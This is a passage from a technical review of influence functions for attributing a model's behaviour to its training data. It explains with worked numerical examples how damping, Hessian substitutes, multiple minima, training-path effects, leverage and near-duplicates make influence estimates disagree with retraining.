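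Damping gives a finite estimate, ε/λ, which depends more on the choice of λ than on anything in the problem. For ε = 0.001, the true shift is 0.1. The damped formula predicts 0.01 with λ = 0.1, which is ten times too small, and 1 with λ = 0.001, which is ten times too large. It gives the correct shift with λ = 0.01, but only for this ε. If the example had a thousandth of the weight (ε = 0.000001), the true shift would be 0.01, and the formula would need λ = 0.0001.

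The predicted shift also scales incorrectly with the size of the perturbation. Making the perturbation eight times larger doubles the true shift but multiplies the predicted shift by eight. The flat direction makes the estimate fail here because removing the example pushes the parameter along that direction, and the measured quantity, θ itself, also changes along it.

### Damping as a penalty on movement

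Adding λ to every eigenvalue looks like a numerical repair, but the damped formula is the exact derivative for a different training problem. Add to the objective a penalty on distance from the trained parameters:

L(θ) − ε ℓₖ(θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ̂‖²

The penalty and its gradient are both zero at θ̂, so a minimum of L at θ̂ is still a minimum when ε = 0. Differentiating the optimality condition as before now gives

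(H + λI) θ′(0) = ∇ℓₖ(θ̂)

where I is the identity matrix. Damped influence therefore predicts what would happen if retraining could not move freely. Kreer and colleagues note the same equivalence. Along a direction with positive curvature μ, the penalty multiplies the predicted movement by μ/(μ + λ). It barely affects directions much steeper than λ, halves the movement where μ = λ, and nearly eliminates it in much flatter directions.

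Weight decay also adds λ to the eigenvalues, but it is part of the training objective, so retraining includes it and the true effect of a removal changes along with the prediction. Damping changes only the prediction, so it cannot be expected to improve agreement in the way Basu and colleagues found with weight decay.

Increasing the damping reduces one error and increases another, and the quartic example shows the two separately. The table compares the formula's estimate with the actual minimum of the penalised objective for ε = 0.001. Without the penalty, the true shift is 0.1.

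| Damping λ | Damped formula | Actual shift with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.068 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.097 |

Under strong damping, the formula is accurate for the penalised problem, but that problem is very different from retraining. Reducing the damping brings the two closer, but the linear approximation then fails. The estimate at λ = 0.01 is correct because two errors cancel.

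The same figures apply to an unpenalised loss with small curvature at its minimum, since μθ²/2 + θ⁴/4 has the same form as the penalised loss. With μ = 0.001, the Hessian is invertible and the minimum is unique, but the undamped formula gives a shift of 1 when the true shift is 0.097. Checking that the Hessian has no zero eigenvalues therefore does not ensure that the estimate is accurate.

### Replacing or truncating the Hessian

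Damping alone deals badly with large negative eigenvalues, so many methods first replace the Hessian with a matrix that has none. The Gauss-Newton Hessian keeps the first of the two averages that make up H and discards the one containing the errors. For a general loss it is

G = average of Jᵢᵀ Rᵢ Jᵢ

where Jᵢ contains the derivatives of the network's outputs on example i with respect to the parameters, and Rᵢ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to those outputs. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes this as linearising the map from parameters to outputs around the current parameters. If the loss is convex in the outputs, as squared error and the usual classification loss are, then G has no negative eigenvalues.

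Suppose training on the product ab overshoots and stops at a = b = √1.1, where the prediction is 1.1. The Hessian there has eigenvalues 2.3 and −0.1, while the Gauss-Newton matrix G has eigenvalues 2.2 and 0. G has no downward curvature, but it still has a flat direction, so it needs damping. As *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes, adding any positive λ makes the matrix positive definite, meaning all its eigenvalues are above zero.

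With squared error or the usual classification loss, the gradient of a training example always lies in directions where G has some curvature, because both are computed from the same output derivatives Jᵢ. The response equation G θ′ = ∇ℓₖ therefore has a solution for every training example, even without damping. This solution can still disagree with retraining, because G omits part of the loss's actual curvature and a test example's gradient may point along directions where G has none. Bae and colleagues showed that the damped Gauss-Newton formula gives the exact influence for the proximal Bregman response function, a form of retraining that penalises changes to the model's other predictions as well as to its parameters.

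Some methods use the empirical Fisher matrix instead, which averages ∇ℓᵢ ∇ℓᵢᵀ over the training examples. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) lists it alongside Gauss-Newton as a substitute that cannot have negative eigenvalues. But it can have the wrong scale. At the minima of the ab example, the squared errors average 0.5, so the empirical Fisher matrix is exactly half the Hessian. The undamped prediction for removing the 2 doubles to −0.4, while the true change is −0.25. Every other prediction also doubles, so the correlation with retraining would not reveal the error.

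Schioppa and colleagues deal with a singular Hessian by holding the parameters fixed along its flat directions. The Hessian is invertible in the remaining directions, so the implicit function theorem applies again. This is equivalent to using the pseudoinverse, and it gives −0.2 at every minimum in the ab example.

Computing all the eigenvectors of a large network's Hessian is impractical, so Arnoldi-based influence approximates the leading ones with the Arnoldi iteration. The iteration repeatedly multiplies a vector by the Hessian, without writing out the matrix, and keeps the part of each result perpendicular to the earlier vectors. Repeated multiplication favours directions with large eigenvalues of either sign. The eigenvectors of the Hessian restricted to the space these vectors span therefore approximate the leading eigenvectors of the full matrix. The method keeps the k eigenvectors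 with the largest absolute eigenvalues and ignores all other directions.

This avoids dividing by numbers close to zero, but it also discards the directions in which the parameters move most easily. Dividing by a curvature of 0.01 multiplies a gradient component by 100, and that contribution is lost if the direction isn't among the k retained. The loss of accuracy may be small if the relevant gradients have little or no component along the discarded directions, as in the ab example, and large otherwise. Large negative eigenvalues are also kept, because eigenvalues are selected by absolute value. The user has to choose k instead of λ.

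### Choosing the damping without retraining

Comparing the estimates with retraining for several values of λ would show which value works best, but it would require the many training runs that influence functions are meant to avoid. Wang and colleagues found that the default λ differs widely among methods that compute essentially the same formula. The defaults were 10⁻⁵ for direct inversion of the Hessian and 10⁻² and 10⁻³ for two iterative methods.

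They measured the effect of such settings with 50 retrained models per experiment, using image classifiers and GPT-2. For one of the iterative methods, raising λ from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² tripled the linear datamodelling score (LDS). The settings also interacted, and the best values varied with the dataset and model. TRAK first compresses the gradients to a chosen number of dimensions. With 8,192 dimensions it scored poorly under weak damping, but once they tuned λ, using more dimensions improved the score. They attribute the earlier finding that TRAK seemed to get worse with more dimensions to poorly tuned damping.

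Other experiments show less sensitivity to damping. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) varied λ from 0.005 to 0.1 for a two-layer network on MNIST and a similar dataset of clothing images. The Spearman correlation with retraining stayed nearly constant for two of the four influence methods and was somewhat less stable for the other two. The network was small and λ varied only twentyfold, so this result doesn't contradict the larger effect that Wang and colleagues found over a hundredfold range.

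Wang and colleagues also propose a way to choose λ from the trained model alone. Let F be the empirical Fisher matrix and g the gradient of the model's output on a test example. For m = 1, 2 and 3, compute

tₘ = gᵀ (F + λI)⁻ᵐ F g

and then the indicator

ξ = t₂ / √(t₁ × t₃)

The indicator ξ compares the average of 1/(μ + λ) over the directions with its root mean square, where μ is the eigenvalue in each direction and both averages are weighted according to the test gradient. It lies between 0 and 1, and is close to 1 when λ is so large that the formula scales nearly all directions equally and the estimate is little more than a product of two gradients. The procedure averages ξ over a set of test examples and picks the λ that brings this average nearest to 0.5.

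The theory behind this rule is incomplete. The proof shows, under technical assumptions that don't always hold, that a correlation closely related to the LDS rises as λ increases from zero. There is also a derived condition under which the correlation is still rising, but computing one side of that condition requires retraining. The indicator is the other side, and the threshold of 0.5 was chosen empirically. Thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 worked about as well.

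They tested the rule in six settings, from logistic regression on MNIST to a ResNet-9 and a transformer trained on music. It generally gave a much better LDS than no damping, and in many cases came close to the best value. No single quantile of the eigenvalues of F worked consistently as an alternative choice of λ. But the LDS measures only ranking, so a λ chosen by the rule could still shrink every predicted effect by a large factor.

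### Replacing the inverse with a covariance

Kreer and colleagues avoid the inverse Hessian by considering many sets of parameters near the trained ones. They define a probability distribution over θ whose density is proportional to

exp(−[ℓ₁(θ) + … + ℓₙ(θ)] − (γ/2) ‖θ − θ̂‖²)

Parameters with a low training loss are more probable, and the setting γ controls how closely the distribution concentrates around the trained model. The Bayesian influence function is the derivative of the average of f over this distribution with respect to the weight of one training example. Differentiating the exponential brings down a factor of −ℓₖ, and differentiating the normalising constant subtracts the product of the averages. The result is a covariance:

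predicted change in average f on removing example k = covariance[ℓₖ(θ), f(θ)]

There is no factor of 1/n because the density uses the sum of the losses. If nearby parameters with higher loss on example k also tend to have higher loss on the test case, the covariance is positive and removing the example should raise the test loss. No step requires the Hessian to be invertible.

The method also estimates a slightly different quantity from the influence formula. For the mean of the original five numbers with γ = 0, the distribution is a bell curve centred on 1 with a variance of 0.2. The covariance predicts a change of −0.2 in the mean, as the formula does. For the test loss ½θ², it predicts a change of −0.18, while retraining gives −0.219. The average loss over the distribution changes by −0.194, because removing a data point widens the distribution as well as moving its centre.

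The difference is larger for the quartic. Suppose there are 1,000 examples, so removing one means ε = 0.001. Replacing the inverse Hessian with the covariance gives a finite predicted shift of 0.021 without damping. This is accurate for the mean of the distribution, but retraining to the minimum gives a shift of 0.1.

When the distribution is close to Gaussian, the leading term of the covariance is the damped influence formula with γ as the damping. The higher-order terms include effects of the loss's shape that the formula ignores. To estimate the covariance, Kreer and colleagues take gradient steps on small batches of data, add random noise to each step and pull the parameters back towards θ̂. At each step they record the losses on the training and test examples, then compute the covariance of these losses.

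They compared the Bayesian method with retraining on CIFAR-10, using the ResNet-9 and 100 random subsets of the training data. Its scores matched those of EK-FAC, a leading approximation to the damped Gauss-Newton formula. It did slightly better with a small pool of training data and slightly worse with a large one, but these differences were within the margin of error. Both methods consistently beat TRAK and a simple comparison of gradients. In a fine-tuning experiment on Pythia-14M, a small language model, the Bayesian method did worse than EK-FAC, which they attribute to the difficulty of sampling parameters for language models.

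In the CIFAR-10 test, the model that supplied the influence scores had trained for eight passes through the data, but the retrained models had trained for only one. The paper also computes the LDS by correlating predictions with outcomes across test images for each subset, instead of the usual way, across subsets for each test image. Its LDS values are therefore hard to compare with those in other papers. When the whole experiment was repeated with five random seeds, the LDS varied substantially, although the two methods agreed within each seed. The paper suggests that either the LDS is unreliable or influence functions in general miss the true effect of individual examples.

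The Bayesian method has several settings, including γ, the step size, the number of samples and a factor that scales the training loss. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, γ was 10,000 and the loss was scaled as if the dataset had 200 examples instead of 47,500. Dividing 10,000 by 200 gives an equivalent damping of 50 for the average loss, while the EK-FAC estimates used 10⁻⁸. The two methods gave similar scores despite this difference, which suggests that a value of λ is hard to interpret without knowing the rest of the method.

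For CIFAR-10, the scores stayed stable over a wide range of settings, provided the sampler discarded its first 100 steps and the recorded losses settled. Some combinations of settings made the sampler diverge. Kreer and colleagues say the best settings are not yet well understood, particularly for language models. On the largest Pythia model they tested, with 2.8 billion parameters, their method was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC for a small set of queries. They could not compare its accuracy on that model because the retraining required too much compute.

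## Many minima and training paths that diverge

Retraining can disagree with the influence formula even when the Hessian is invertible and there is no damping, because a neural network's loss has many minima. The formula doesn't require a convex loss, but it can be compared with retraining only if retraining ends near the original solution, which the formula doesn't ensure.

### A nearby minimum without convexity

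Theorem 1 of Schioppa and colleagues assumes only that the loss L is smooth and that its Hessian at θ̂ is invertible. Under these assumptions, for every small enough ε, exactly one point θ(ε) near θ̂ gives the changed loss, L − εℓₖ, the same gradient that L has at θ̂. These points form a curve whose slope at θ̂ is the usual response.

If θ̂ is a stationary point, meaning the gradient there is zero, every θ(ε) is a stationary point of the changed loss for that ε. If θ̂ is a minimum, θ(ε) is also a minimum for small ε, because the eigenvalues of the Hessian change continuously and so stay positive.

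The theorem doesn't settle whether training will reach θ(ε). Schioppa and colleagues point out that the formula ignores the training path.

One parameter is enough to show the problem. Let the average loss be

(θ² − 1)²/4 − cθ

This loss has valleys near −1 and 1 and a hump near 0, and c tilts it slightly to one side. With c = 0.01, gradient descent from 0 moves right and stops at about 1.005. If removing an example changes c to −0.01, this adds 0.02θ to the loss. The curvature at the minimum is about 2, so the formula predicts a shift of −0.02/2 = −0.01.

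As the theorem guarantees, there is a minimum near the old one, at about 0.995. A warm start reaches it, so the formula, which predicts how the old minimum moves, is nearly exact. A cold start from 0 now moves left and ends at about −1.005. This is a shift of about −2, about 200 times what the formula predicts.

Most starting points would not show this failure. The top of the hump is at −0.01 before the removal and 0.01 after it, so only a start between those values leads to a different valley. If the start is drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, that happens in 1% of runs. Those runs are still enough to make the average shift about −0.03, three times the prediction.

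### Cold starts on a flat valley floor

Cold and warm starts can also lead to different parameters when the loss is convex. If a quadratic loss has too few examples to determine all the parameters, many settings fit equally well. Bae and colleagues note that gradient descent then reaches the minimum nearest its starting point. The gradient has no component along the flat directions, so the parameters never move that way.

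Take a model that predicts ax₁ + bx₂, trained with squared error on two examples. The inputs (1, 1) and (1, 0) both have target 2, so only a = 2, b = 0 fits both. If we remove the second example, every setting with a + b = 2 fits the first. A warm start is already at such a setting and stays at (2, 0), but a cold start from (0, 0) goes to (1, 1). The cold-started model then predicts 1 instead of 2 for the input (1, 0).

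The influence formula predicts no change because the model fitted the removed example exactly, so the gradient of that example's loss was zero. This prediction matches retraining from a warm start but not from a cold start. The loss was convex, and its Hessian was invertible before the removal.

Bae and colleagues also measured this gap between cold and warm starts in neural networks. In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) trained networks with two hidden layers on two small regression datasets. Several gradient-based scores, including influence functions, agreed to some extent with the effect of leaving an example out of further training, but were nearly uncorrelated with the effect of leaving it out and retraining from scratch.

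### The response, one step at a time

An alternative to assuming where training ends is to differentiate each training step. Let Lₜ be the loss on the batch at step t and ηₜ the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. With example k downweighted by ε, gradient descent makes the update

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜ [∇Lₜ(θₜ) − ε ∇ℓₖ(θₜ)]

Write rₜ for the derivative of θₜ with respect to ε at ε = 0. The starting parameters don't depend on ε, so r₀ = 0. Differentiating the update gives

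rₜ₊₁ = (I − ηₜHₜ) rₜ + ηₜ ∇ℓₖ(θₜ)

where Hₜ is the Hessian of Lₜ at the parameters of the original run. The last term is the push from downweighting the example at this step. The term before it carries forward the effect of all earlier pushes, which positive curvature shrinks (if the learning rate is small) and negative curvature enlarges.

Applying the rule repeatedly gives the final response:

r_T = sum over t of ηₜ (I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) … (I − ηₜ₊₁Hₜ₊₁) ∇ℓₖ(θₜ)

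*Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (Hara, Nitanda and Maehara, 2019) derives this product for ordinary small-batch training, where example k contributes only at the steps that use it. Theorem 2 of Schioppa and colleagues gives the equivalent recursion for any smooth change to the loss.

The recursion also shows when the influence formula is right. Suppose training starts at a minimum and continues with a constant learning rate η on the full dataset. Along a direction with curvature μ, the response after T steps is

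[1 − (1 − ημ)ᵀ]/μ × the gradient of ℓₖ in that direction

The exponent T is the number of training steps. As T increases, the expression converges to the gradient divided by μ, which is the influence formula, if the curvature is positive and the learning rate is small, but it grows exponentially if the curvature is negative.

In the two-valley example, the prediction is still wrong even when we follow the training path. When training starts from θ = 0 with c = 0.01 and very small steps, the derivative of θ with respect to c rises to about 40 as θ leaves the hump, then falls to about 0.5 in the right-hand valley. Multiplying 0.5 by the change in c, −0.02, again predicts a final shift of −0.01. The derivative is correct for a tiny change in c, but this change is large enough to send training into the other valley.

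Hara and colleagues tested the recursion against retraining that used the same starting parameters and the same batches, minus the removed example. They trained small networks, with two layers of eight units, on 200 examples from each of three datasets. Kendall's tau between the estimated and actual rankings (1 means identical orders) averaged 0.75, 0.45 and 0.45 for the recursion, and 0.54, 0.37 and 0.27 for the influence formula. They used heavy damping of 1.0 for the formula, which may have lowered its scores.

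### What TracIn leaves out

TracIn, a popular attribution method, also follows the training run but uses no Hessian. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, credit a training example with the fall in test loss at each step that uses it. When every step uses a single example, these credits add up exactly to the total fall in test loss over training. They approximate each credit with a product of gradients:

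TracIn score = sum of ηₜ ∇f(θₜ)ᵀ ∇ℓₖ(θₜ) over the steps that use example k

In practice they evaluate the gradients at a few saved checkpoints.

Schioppa and colleagues object that TracIn's sum cannot describe retraining. It replaces every factor (I − ηₜHₜ) in the parameter response with I, so it treats an early change in the parameters as if it persisted unchanged to the end of training. They consider a loss that differs from the original at only one step. TracIn then has a single term, although the changed parameters alter the gradient at every later step.

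Leaving out the curvature term can produce a large error. Suppose training starts at the mean of the five numbers 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, then continues without the 2 at a learning rate of 0.1. The recursion predicts that the estimate moves by −0.13 after 10 steps and −0.199 after 50, approaching −0.2. Adding up the pushes without the curvature term gives −0.2 after 10 steps and −1 after 50, and the sum keeps growing. The true change levels off at −0.25.

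The objection applies to using TracIn to predict the result of retraining, but Pruthi and colleagues define it as explaining the change in test loss over one training run. They say that influence functions instead mimic dropping an example and retraining. The 2022 survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* draws the same distinction. Pruthi and colleagues prefer explaining a single run partly because training data can contain duplicates. Deleting one of several copies may change nothing, even if the copies together matter a great deal.

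### How fast two runs can separate

The recursion gives the right derivative, but a derivative predicts a finite change well only if the parameters respond almost linearly over that range. Schioppa and colleagues therefore ask how far apart the original and changed runs can get. Each step adds to the distance because the weight has changed. It can also enlarge the existing distance because the two runs now compute gradients at different parameters.

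Theorem 3 turns this into a bound. Suppose both runs stay in a bounded region, where changing the weight by ε changes the gradient by at most Cε. Suppose also that the loss and its gradient change by at most A times the distance moved. Let S be the sum of the learning rates over all T steps. Then

distance after T steps ≤ CεS × (1 + e^(2AS))

The exponential comes from compounding, since each step can multiply the distance by up to 1 + ηₜA.

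Schioppa and colleagues call the bound pessimistic, and for a convex problem it can be far too large. In the five-number example, 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 give S = 10, and the bound on the shift is more than a billion, but the actual shift never exceeds 0.25. The bound ignores whether the loss curves upward or downward, so it allows the gap between the two runs to grow even where the loss pulls them together.

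They conclude from the bound that the first-order approximation breaks down as S increases, but this doesn't follow from the theorem alone. For any fixed length of training, the bound is proportional to ε, so it is compatible with a very large but linear response. A longer run may need a smaller ε for the linear prediction to hold, and only experiments can show whether the change in weight from removing one example is small enough.

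They measured the separation with BERT, a language model they fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of sentences, and with a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. From an intermediate checkpoint, they continued training with and without extra weight ε on 16 training examples. Both runs used the same batches in the same order and the same random numbers for dropout, which switches off random units during training, so the changed weight was the only source of divergence.

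The distance between the runs' parameters grew exponentially with the summed learning rate, quickly at first and then more slowly. For BERT's slower phase, a straight line fitted the logarithm of the distance well (R² of at least 0.9), with a slope between 30 and 130. At BERT's original learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the distance would double every 530 to 2,300 steps.

The fitted slope changed with ε, so the response was not linear over the range of weights tested. If the distance were proportional to ε, changing ε would move the line up or down on the logarithmic scale without altering its slope. The exponential growth is weaker evidence of nonlinearity.

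Distance between parameters can still exaggerate the problem, because parameters can move along flat directions without changing the model's predictions. Whether influence estimates fail depends on how the test losses change.

### Predictions that fade

To check the test losses, Schioppa and colleagues picked 32 training examples and 16 test examples. They computed influence scores at one checkpoint and then continued training from it 32 times, each time subtracting 1/100 of one training example's loss at every step. At each step they measured how much the test losses differed from those of an unchanged run, and correlated these 512 differences with the 512 influence scores. They repeated the experiment nine times with different examples, again with a fixed batch order.

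For BERT, the Pearson correlation was high after a few steps, then fell quickly and fluctuated around zero. For the ResNet, it was never high, and TracIn's correlation peaked at about 0.3 before declining more slowly. Computing TracIn from three checkpoints instead of one did not help on BERT. The choice of optimiser mattered more, since the correlation fell more slowly when BERT was fine-tuned with plain gradient descent instead of Adam, which rescales the step for each parameter.

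The choice of solver also affected the result. When the Hessian-based scores were computed with the conjugate gradient method, the correlation stayed around zero from the beginning. That method assumes that all of the Hessian's eigenvalues are positive, so the experiments switched to the conjugate residual method, which does not, to avoid mistaking a solver failure for a failure of the influence formula.

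Schioppa and colleagues conclude that influence functions can predict only a limited number of fine-tuning steps, and that testing them against retraining from scratch is incorrect. They then used the scores in this limited way. To correct a wrong prediction, they found the 50 training examples that most supported it, relabelled them and fine-tuned on them for at most 50 steps. On BERT this worked much better than relabelling random examples with the same label as the wrong prediction. On the ResNet it raised the success rate by only 2% on average. (They found the examples with Arnoldi-based influence because it was cheaper.)

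The experiments support the conclusion for these scores and perturbations, but the perturbations were much larger than a removal. In a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, removing one image changes its weight by 1/50,000, while subtracting 1/100 of its loss at every step changes it by 500 times as much. The image's net weight becomes negative, so the network is trained to get it wrong. A change this large makes the effect easier to measure, but a linear prediction is also likely to fail sooner.

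The scores also came from a single checkpoint and stayed fixed while training continued, so they could go out of date as the gradients and curvature changed, even if the true response remained linear. Fading therefore doesn't show that a derivative computed along the whole path would fail. Later experiments with such derivatives found first-order predictions that held over entire runs.

### Smaller changes and later checkpoints

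Wei and colleagues repeated the fading test using the weight change that corresponds to removing one example, 1/n at every step. They averaged the results over 100 random batch orders and compared eight kinds of score on six datasets. Four were tables of numbers, on which they trained small networks. The others were CIFAR-10 and SST-2, the sentiment data that Schioppa and colleagues used for BERT.

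On the tabular data, scores based on gradient products agreed well with further training at first, but the agreement then declined. For influence functions computed with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, agreement mostly held steady, and sometimes improved, over as many as 500 passes through the data. But it never matched the best agreement that the gradient products reached early on.

Curvature can explain this pattern without any exponential divergence. Over the first few steps, the parameters move along each direction by about ηT times the gradient in that direction, as a gradient product assumes. Later they converge along the steep directions while still moving along the flat ones, so the gradient product gives the wrong relative sizes. Dividing by the Hessian describes this later stage better.

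This is good evidence that influence estimates don't have to fade, but only for small networks under mild training conditions. Wei and colleagues used a tenth of the original learning rate for further training, which limits how far the runs can diverge. When they used Adam instead, the Hessian-based scores rose and then fell on the two regression datasets. On CIFAR-10 and the sentiment data, every method agreed much less with further training, and the conjugate gradient version of the influence formula was too slow to run.

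How quickly runs separate also depends on when the change is made. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found that even tiny perturbations early in training reliably make otherwise identical runs diverge, and that this effect diminishes rapidly as training goes on. They measured the distance between the two networks' parameters and whether the loss rises along the straight line between them, which would suggest that the networks lie in different valleys. They also repeated the comparison after reordering the hidden units to match, since two networks can differ only in the order of their units.

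A cold start goes through this early phase without the example, while a warm start from a late checkpoint skips the phase. Schioppa and colleagues found that BERT's scores faded in the same way from a later checkpoint, so starting later does not always prevent the fading. But they were fine-tuning a pre-trained BERT, so even the earlier checkpoint came long after its training began. The ResNet started from random parameters, so it would better test whether a later checkpoint slows the fading, but they report that comparison only for BERT.

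## Removing a whole example instead of an infinitesimal weight

When the loss is convex and has a single minimum, training runs can't diverge from one another, but the influence formula is still wrong because it extrapolates from a derivative to the removal of a whole example. For least squares, an exact formula gives the error and shows when it is large.

### The leverage correction

Suppose a linear model predicts xᵢᵀθ for an example with inputs xᵢ and target yᵢ, with loss ½(xᵢᵀθ − yᵢ)². Let A be the sum of the matrices xᵢxᵢᵀ over all n examples, which is n times the Hessian. Write rₖ = xₖᵀθ̂ − yₖ for the model's error on example k. The gradient of that example's loss is rₖxₖ, so the influence formula predicts the parameter shift

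influence estimate = A⁻¹ xₖ rₖ

After the removal, the summed loss on the other examples has the second-derivative matrix A − xₖxₖᵀ. Its gradient at θ̂ is −rₖxₖ, because the gradients of all n examples add up to zero. The loss is quadratic, so the shift to its new minimum is

exact change = (A − xₖxₖᵀ)⁻¹ xₖ rₖ

The two expressions differ only in the matrix they invert. The Sherman-Morrison identity relates the two inverses:

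(A − xxᵀ)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ + A⁻¹xxᵀA⁻¹ / (1 − xᵀA⁻¹x)

Write hₖ for xₖᵀA⁻¹xₖ. Multiplying the identity by xₖ gives A⁻¹xₖ × [1 + hₖ/(1 − hₖ)], and the bracket equals 1/(1 − hₖ). Therefore

exact change = influence estimate / (1 − hₖ)

The number hₖ is the example's leverage, which ranges from 0 to 1. It is how much the model's prediction for example k rises when the target yₖ rises by 1. For the five numbers, every input is 1 and A is 5, so each leverage is 0.2. The predicted change from removing the 2 was −0.2, and dividing it by 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 gives the true change of −0.25.

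An influence estimate therefore captures a fraction 1 − hₖ of the true change. When the data determine all p parameters, the leverages add up to p, so the average leverage is p/n and the average fraction captured is 1 − p/n. With 10 parameters and 50,000 examples, the estimates miss 0.02% of the change on average. With half as many parameters as examples, they miss about half of it. An example with leverage 1 is the only one that determines some combination of the parameters, so removing it makes the Hessian singular.

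The estimates can rank examples in the wrong order, but only if the examples differ in leverage. An example with an estimate of 0.3 and leverage 0.1 has a true effect of 0.33, while one with an estimate of 0.2 and leverage 0.6 has a true effect of 0.5. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, prove that the formula can pick the wrong example as the most influential even in linear regression. They add that this can happen even when estimates and true effects are highly correlated overall, because the errors are largest for extreme data points.

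### The Newton step

Newton's method minimises a function by approximating it with a quadratic, jumping to the quadratic's minimum and repeating. The Newton step estimate makes one such jump from θ̂, using the loss on the examples that remain after removing a set S:

influence estimate = (sum of ∇²ℓᵢ over all n examples)⁻¹ × (sum of ∇ℓᵢ over S)

Newton step = (sum of ∇²ℓᵢ over the examples outside S)⁻¹ × (sum of ∇ℓᵢ over S)

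The influence-function estimate and the Newton step both evaluate every derivative at θ̂, but the Newton step also subtracts the removed examples' curvature from the Hessian. For least squares, the Newton step therefore gives the exact retrained parameters, however many examples are removed.

For other losses an error remains, because the curvature changes as the parameters move. The earlier quartic example, with a curvature of 0.001 at the minimum, shows this error on its own. The removed example's loss is linear and has no curvature, so the Newton step and the influence formula both predict a shift of 1, while the true shift is 0.097.

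The Newton step also takes much more computation, because it needs a new inverse Hessian for each set of removed examples, while an influence calculation can reuse one for every set. Newton-step estimates aren't additive either, so you can't score each example once and then sum the scores for any group.

### Large groups in logistic regression

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested how far the formula can extrapolate. They trained penalised logistic regression on five datasets, including spam emails, hospital records and MNIST. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups, each containing 0.25% to 25% of the training examples, and retrained without each group in turn. To make the formula fail, they made many of the groups coherent, such as clusters of similar examples or the examples with the highest influence on a test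 case.

The predictions ranked the groups well, with Spearman correlations with retraining between 0.89 and 0.99 for test predictions, test loss and loss on the removed examples. But the predicted effects were generally too small, often much too small. The exception was groups whose removal was predicted to lower the test loss. For these groups, the errors in the parameters and in the test loss shift the estimate in opposite directions, as they did for the five numbers.

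Koh and colleagues split the total error into the gap between the influence estimate and a Newton step, and the gap between the Newton step and retraining. On most of the datasets where they computed it, the Newton step was close to retraining, so nearly all of the influence formula's error came from keeping the removed examples' curvature in the Hessian. They could not explain the high correlations. Their theory allows the ratio between the influence estimate and the Newton step to vary widely from group to group when the penalty is weak, as it was in these experiments. On synthetic data, they constructed groups for which the two had opposite signs. The good ranking is therefore not guaranteed to hold for other datasets or groups.

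### Near-duplicates

The influence estimate for a group of examples is the sum of the estimates for its members, but the true effect of removing the group generally isn't the sum of the individual effects. The difference is large when the group contains near-duplicates. For example, suppose a one-parameter model that predicts θx is trained on four examples. Two have input 2 and targets 4 and 3.8, and the other two have input 1 and target 0. The fitted slope is 1.56.

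Removing the example with target 4 changes the slope by −0.29, and removing the one with target 3.8 changes it by −0.23. In both cases the remaining near-duplicate keeps the slope high. Removing both examples reduces the slope to 0, a change of −1.56, which is three times the sum of the two separate changes. The influence formula predicts a change of −0.31 for the pair, a fifth of the true change.

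For least squares, the exact change on removing a set S has the same form as before, with a matrix in place of the leverage:

exact change = A⁻¹ X_Sᵀ (I − M)⁻¹ r_S, with M = X_S A⁻¹ X_Sᵀ

Here the rows of X_S are the inputs of the removed examples, and r_S lists the model's errors on them. The diagonal entries of M are the leverages of these examples. The other entries, the cross-leverages, measure how much one example's target affects another's fitted value. For the near-duplicates, all four entries of M are 0.4. The influence formula sets M to zero, so it ignores both the leverages and the cross-leverages.

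Hu and colleagues show that removing all c identical copies of an example with leverage h has c(1 − h)/(1 − ch) times the effect of removing one copy. With two copies and a leverage of 0.4, the factor is 6, and it grows without limit as h approaches 1/c. They also describe cancellation, in which removing two examples together has a smaller effect than removing one of them, even though removing either one alone raises the measured quantity.

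Summing the separate effects of near-duplicates understates the effect of removing them together but overstates the effect of adding them together. When the dataset contains only the two examples with target 0, the slope is 0. Adding the example with target 4 raises the slope by 1.33 and adding the one with target 3.8 raises it by 1.27, but adding both raises it by only 1.56.

### Rescaled influence functions

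Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, propose a compromise between the influence formula and the Newton step. They compute a Newton step for each removed example on its own and add the results. For logistic regression this means dividing each influence estimate by 1 − hᵢ, with a leverage adapted to the logistic loss:

hᵢ = ŷᵢ(1 − ŷᵢ) × xᵢᵀ A⁻¹ xᵢ

where ŷᵢ is the predicted probability and A is now the summed Hessian of the logistic losses. No further matrix inversion is necessary, and the scores still add up over a group.

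The experiments used logistic regression models with 512 to 3,294 parameters, trained on 1,600 to 9,600 examples. The inputs were images, emails and sounds, and a pre-trained network turned most of them into fixed lists of numbers. Each experiment removed 0.1% to 5% of the training set, either at random or in coherent groups. The rescaled estimates mostly lay close to the retraining results and to the Newton step, while the ordinary estimates were usually too small. The gap between the two estimates depended on the ratio of examples to parameters, as the leverage formula implies. On film reviews with 512 parameters, they agreed when there were far more examples than parameters, and the ordinary estimates got worse as the dataset shrank. A strong penalty on the parameters also closed the gap.

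Rubinstein and Hopkins offer an explanation for the correlations that puzzled Koh and colleagues. If most examples need a similar rescaling factor, influence estimates are roughly proportional to the true effects, but too small because the factor is always above 1. The ranking should then fail when the factors differ, and it did in a task of classifying cats and dogs. Groups chosen in different ways had different ratios of predicted to actual effect, so the influence formula ranked them incorrectly. The rescaled estimates stayed accurate.

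Rescaling corrects for each example's own leverage but ignores cross-leverages. For the two near-duplicates, it gives −0.52, the sum of the exact effects of removing each one alone, but removing both causes a change of −1.56. The theorem that bounds the distance between the rescaled estimate and the Newton step assumes that different examples overlap little, which is plausible for random data with many dimensions but false for near-duplicates. The rescaled estimates were also visibly off on the sound recordings and on the smallest samples of film reviews.

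### How the errors grow

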